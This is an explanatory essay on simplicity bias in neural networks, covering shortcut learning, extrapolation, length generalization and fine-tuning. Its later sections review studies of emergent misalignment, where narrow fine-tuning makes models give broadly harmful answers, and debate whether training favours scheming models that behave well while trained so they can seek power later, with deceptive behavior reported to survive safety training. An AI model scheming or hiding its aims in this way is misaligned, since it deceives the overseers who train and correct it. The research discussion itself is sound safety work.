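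The account also suggests why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the perfect but complex inputs. Suppose a rule based on those inputs takes C bits to describe. On its own, the rule saves about one bit per label, so it shortens the total description after about C examples. If a simple input already determines 90 percent of the labels, the complex rule saves only about 0.1 bits per label, so it needs about 10C examples. A dataset large enough for a network to learn the complex feature in isolation can therefore be too small to make the network switch to it from the simple one.

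### When less simplicity bias helps

The bias that leads networks to learn shortcuts also helps them avoid fitting noise. Gradient starvation, for example, can keep a network from learning weak features that match the training labels only by chance. Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy on several tasks by strengthening the preference for simple functions. A method that weakens this preference everywhere would lose these benefits.

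One approach is to train several models and force them to differ. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, penalize similarity between the models' input gradients, which pushes some of them toward features that ordinary training ignores. Choosing the right model still requires information about the data it will be used on.

Changing the architecture is another option. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned new activation functions for particular tasks. On images, the best ones were nearly identical to standard ones. On tabular data, regression, shortcut problems and modular arithmetic, the best ones outperformed standard ones and favoured more complex functions.

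Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied a similar method to transformers. They replaced the main nonlinear functions with adjustable curves, fitted these on held-out data, then froze them and trained new models from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the new models learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. But most of these gains didn't carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the standard one. On English text and computer code, the improvements were smaller but transferred much better.

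These results show that a standard transformer is not the best starting point for every task. Teney and colleagues optimized each design for a single task, so it remains open whether one architecture could suit them all. A design may learn faster because its bias matches the task better, not because it favours more complex functions.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

Shortcuts matter when familiar features appear in new combinations. Extrapolation concerns inputs outside the range of the training data, where the data don't constrain the function.

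A ReLU network eventually becomes linear in every direction. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at most once along a straight ray, and after the last switch the output changes at a constant rate. Deeper networks also have a finite number of linear pieces along any ray. Suppose a network has fitted x² closely between 0 and 2, with no kinks further out. Its slope at x = 2 is about 4, so at x = 10 it predicts about 4 + 8·4 = 36 instead of 100.

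An infinitely wide network can have kinks arbitrarily far out, so this argument doesn't cover it. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Keyulu Xu and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime still approach linear functions along every ray. They also show that such networks can extrapolate a linear target correctly if the training data cover enough directions.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images differed more from the training data, classifiers' predictions often moved toward a constant close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. If 90 percent of training examples belong to one class, for instance, that best prediction gives the class a probability of 0.9. The researchers attribute this shift to the network's internal features, which become smaller on unfamiliar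 images, so the fixed bias terms determine more of the output.

The tendency toward a constant is compatible with linear growth along rays, because blurring a photograph or turning it into a sketch changes its content without moving it ever further from the origin. This tendency is an empirical regularity with exceptions, so it doesn't guarantee cautious predictions on every unfamiliar input.

### The lowest-degree solution

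For functions of bits, one can test extrapolation by holding a bit fixed during training. Suppose the target is x1·x2 but x1 is always +1 in the training data. Every function

c·x1·x2 + (1 − c)·x2

then fits perfectly, whatever the value of c. The lowest-degree solution puts as little squared weight as possible on the longest products, then on the next longest, and so on. Here it sets c = 0 and returns x2. When x1 = −1, the correct answer is −x2, so this solution is wrong every time.

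*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) found that several models, including some transformers, learn such solutions. A kernel calculation shows how close a lazy network comes to one. The network minimizes the sum of each product's squared weight divided by its eigenvalue, so the weight on x1·x2 is c = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues for x2 and x1·x2. If λ₂ is a hundredth of λ₁, then c is about 0.01, and at x1 = −1 the network outputs about 0.98·x2, which still has the wrong sign. With larger learning rates, or in some networks that learn features, Abbe and colleagues found "leaky" solutions that keep more weight on longer products.

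The preference is harmless if the fixed bit is irrelevant. The training data would be the same if the bit mattered, so whether the lowest-degree solution is right depends on the task.

### Generalizing to longer inputs

Training on short inputs can have the same effect as holding some bits fixed. Suppose the target is the product of ten bits, but the last five are always +1 during training. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data is the product of the first five bits, which is right only half the time when all ten bits vary.

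Yet transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjecture that this tends to happen when a short program in the language RASP solves the task at every length. RASP's operations correspond to computations that transformer layers can perform. The choice of language matters because parity has a short program in ordinary programming languages but is hard for transformers. The paper also gives an example where the conjecture correctly predicts a transformer's behavior and the lowest-degree rule does not.

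Copying a sequence illustrates the conjecture. If every token is different, a short program can copy a sequence of any length by finding the earlier occurrence of the token it just wrote and then writing the token that followed it. If tokens repeat, the program can find the wrong occurrence. The copying task in Teney and colleagues' 2026 experiments has only eight different tokens, so every sequence longer than eight repeats at least one. A standard transformer trained on lengths of 2 to 10 failed completely on longer sequences.

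Replacing the model's position markers with ALiBi, which weakens attention over longer distances, gave some success on slightly longer inputs. Fitted nonlinear functions extended that success to still longer inputs. However, the researchers fitted those functions on sequences of up to 15 tokens, so only the tests on lengths 16 to 20 involved sequences longer than any used to design or train the model.

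Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, developed a related idea into a theorem. They prove that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on a broad family of tasks if it chooses among transformers that fit the shorter inputs by minimizing a penalty based partly on weight norms. Their theory also predicted where trained transformers succeeded and failed on a range of algorithmic tasks. However, the theorem assumes that the learner minimizes this penalty and doesn't derive that preference from gradient descent.

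## Predicting the behavior of large trained models

Predicting a trained model's behavior from a simplicity bias requires a measure of simplicity that is practical to compute, a proof or observed regularity showing that training favors simplicity in that sense, and a ranking of the candidate behaviors by that measure. Matrix completion has all three. Singular values are easy to compute, gradient descent from a small initialization tends toward low rank, and one can compare the ranks of two matrices that fit the known entries. For a language model, the candidates might be "refuses dangerous requests in every language" and "refuses them only in English". None of the measures discussed so far gives a practical way to tell which is simpler.

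Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep networks minimize any precise kind of complexity among functions with low loss, and if so, whether it is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, weight norm or something else.

Regularities in large models can also be hard to match to a theory. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. OpenFold seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, so its predictions early in training look like the final structures flattened into fewer dimensions. This resembles the way linear networks learn singular components, but Biderman and colleagues find it unclear which simplicity bias the pattern reflects.

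### Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. Most of what the fine-tuned model has learned was in its starting weights, so simplicity here means a small change to the pretrained model.

In the two-weight example, suppose pretraining left the weights at (2, −1) and fine-tuning uses only the input (1, 2) with target 5. The weights then move to (3, 1).

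| Input | Cosine with the training input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.89 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Training a linear model on one input changes its outputs most on inputs that point in nearly the same direction. A lazy network behaves similarly, except that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are. There is evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly lazy. If so, fine-tuning on narrow data should change behavior most on prompts that the pretrained model represents similarly to the training data.

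Many experiments also restrict the change to the weights directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds to each chosen weight matrix a trainable product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-1 change has 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The change has low rank by design, so this isn't evidence of implicit bias.

### Emergent misalignment

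Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored", which researchers call emergent misalignment. At least two kinds of solution fit such training data: a model that misbehaves only in the narrow domain, and one that misbehaves broadly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability and found the broad solution much easier to reach. If so, training on such data has an implicit bias toward the broad solution.

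The most direct way to study such a bias is to keep the data fixed and vary the training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behavior on other questions, which might indicate a different kind of solution. With 24 test questions, the largest gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale, but gaps in such small samples are mostly noise. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest gap was about 2 points, and lower training loss generally went with more harmful answers, whatever the schedule.

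Changing the schedule therefore didn't lead training to a narrower solution. This is weak evidence about implicit bias in general, because all the runs used LoRA, the same starting model and the same dataset.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the pretrained model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, for each test prompt. A linear model fitted to features of these activations explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Fitting the linear model required scores from the fine-tuned model on other questions, so this method can't predict the effect before any fine-tuning.

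They also compared how fine-tuning changed the activations for training prompts and test prompts. The more a test prompt's original activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similar the two changes were. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in similarity, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 percent. Nearly lazy fine-tuning would produce the middle-layer result, but the result doesn't show that the fine-tuning was lazy.

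Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a similar idea to predict which prompts would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Using activations from the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to draw more harmful answers. For answers given before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

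Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, so the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the score for a single prompt. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Open-ended prompts leave more room for harmful answers and lay closer to three of the four datasets, so open-endedness could explain part of the effect there. It can't easily explain the effect for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness had no strong negative correlation.

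Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question greatly changed how harmful the answers were, but the correlation with distance stayed between −0.12 and −0.06. Paraphrasing gave similarly weak results. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but, like the linear model above, it requires results from after fine-tuning.

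Li and colleagues give evidence that fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on insecure code produces different internal changes, rather than a single, simple change that makes the model "evil" everywhere. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing that model's own "misalignment direction" from its activations lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

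### Effects of the data

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data while keeping its content the same. For instance, instead of asking "What kind of music do you like?", the user asks for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average, and the advice or chat format produced more misalignment than the code format. This is an effect of the data, but the distance results suggest it may occur because prompts that ask for advice are closer to ordinary questions in the model's activations.

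Answer length can have a large effect too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase reproduced emergent misalignment. In the second, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, and the model stayed aligned through the third. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

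Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle. Their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, and it is strongest against the claim that a little safe data gives lasting protection. The study also shows how easily an effect of the data can be mistaken for a property of training. Without the length control, the model's resistance to the second round of risky advice would have looked like a bias toward aligned solutions.

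### Would training favour scheming?

Some researchers have used simplicity to predict a much more consequential behavior. A scheming model behaves well in training for ulterior ends, such as gaining power later. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines an argument that training might favour such models, which has roughly these premises:

1. Training favours models that are simple in some relevant sense.
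2. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a more specific goal. The simplest goal that leads to scheming is therefore probably simpler.
3. This difference is large enough to affect which model training produces.
4. The path that training takes can be ignored.

A related argument relies on counting rather than simplicity. Because many more goals are compatible with scheming, the argument goes, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a reason to think training avoids it.

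In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. In the parody, networks must compute fairly specific functions to generalize, while networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data, so there are "more" overfitting networks and training should produce one. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples, and almost all of them fail on other sums, yet the network generalized. By rewarding failure, researchers have found networks that fit their training data and fail on new data, but ordinary training avoids them.

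The parody shows that counting functions doesn't predict what training finds. Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope, argues that this doesn't show scheming is unlikely. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, we can reasonably think he probably ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing, although the city has more cinemas than golf courses, gives us little evidence about where he ate. Similarly, the absence of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against scheming. A leading candidate for what prevents overfitting is simplicity bias, which the argument for scheming relies on.

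Evan Hubinger, another participant in that discussion, proposes counting programs instead of functions and halving a program's weight for each extra bit it must specify. Suppose an aligned goal takes 20 bits to specify and each scheming goal takes 25. Fifteen of those 25 bits make the goal long-term and the other 10 can be anything, so there are 1,024 scheming goals. Each has 1/32 of the aligned goal's weight, so together they have 32 times its weight. This version avoids the parody, because programs that memorize data must specify many bits. Belrose answers that the weighting is a substantive assumption and that nothing shows it applies to neural networks.

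### Testing the premises

The first premise is vague unless it specifies a measure of simplicity. The evidence for biases toward low rank, low frequency and low degree comes from matrices and functions whose complexity researchers can calculate, and it doesn't show which goals are simpler. Belrose and Pope argue that the bias toward low frequency counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. But a switch that rarely occurs can have very low average sensitivity, as does the earlier function that outputs +1 only when all 20 bits are +1. A bias toward low degree would still count against that function, because its degree is high.

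On the second premise, Carlsmith points out that a schemer must also represent the intended goal, since it has to understand what its trainers want. So the saving can come only from making the model pursue one concept instead of another that it already has. Scheming may also require extra reasoning, for example about when to stop cooperating, which could cancel the saving.

Carlsmith then estimates the saving. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith considers this very small, but its importance depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions, not on its share of the parameters. If probability halved with every extra bit, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10^15. The direct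 measurements of how random weights favour simple functions come from tiny networks, so they don't settle the third premise for large ones.

The fourth premise fits poorly with much of what is known about training. The solution that greedy low-rank learning reaches depends on the training path, and a shortcut learned early can keep a network from learning anything else. Ignoring the path also leads to odd predictions. In Carlsmith's example, if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might pursue hydrogen instead. The results on emergent misalignment count against this prediction, since the effects of fine-tuning were strongest near the training data. But they concern harmful answers rather than long-term goals, so the comparison is only suggestive.

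Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be quite small. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The simplicity biases established so far support neither a figure that low nor a prediction that scheming is likely. Hubinger also cites experiments in which deliberately trained deceptive behavior survived later safety training in large models but not in small ones. These experiments show that such behavior can persist, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce it.

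### Learning mechanics and its limits

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. By analogy with physics, it would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, instead of tracking every weight.

The best-known regularity of this kind is the scaling law, in which the loss on new data falls as a power of computation, data or parameters. If the exponent for computation were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would multiply the loss by about 0.89. Laboratories use such laws to plan training runs, but researchers measure the exponents from smaller runs, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably derive them from the data and architecture. Theory has been more useful for choosing training settings. Besides the transfer of learning rates between widths, it predicts that with optimizers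 such as Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the rate.

Simon and colleagues cite diffusion models with different architectures that generate nearly identical images from the same starting noise. This suggests that different architectures can share inductive biases, and that one trained model can help predict another's outputs. Predicting the images this way still requires training a model.

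Sceptics object that decades of work have not produced a theory, that theorists understand only systems far simpler than language models, and that what matters is a model's high-level behavior. Simon and colleagues reply that large models have only recently given researchers so many regularities to explain, and that partial theories are already useful. They largely agree with the third objection. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from questions about goals.

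Biderman and colleagues also want a predictive theory, and they describe what researchers can and can't yet predict. Researchers can forecast the loss and some benchmark scores before training, but they can't reliably forecast which passages a large model will memorize, even with the help of smaller or partly trained models. They also can't choose training data that will make an image generator show women in a given profession at a chosen rate, since matching that rate in the training images isn't enough.

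Some behaviors may not be predictable from the training setup alone. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which models that differed only in their random seeds fell into distinct groups that generalized differently. In such cases, even a complete account of the implicit bias would give only the probability of each behavior.
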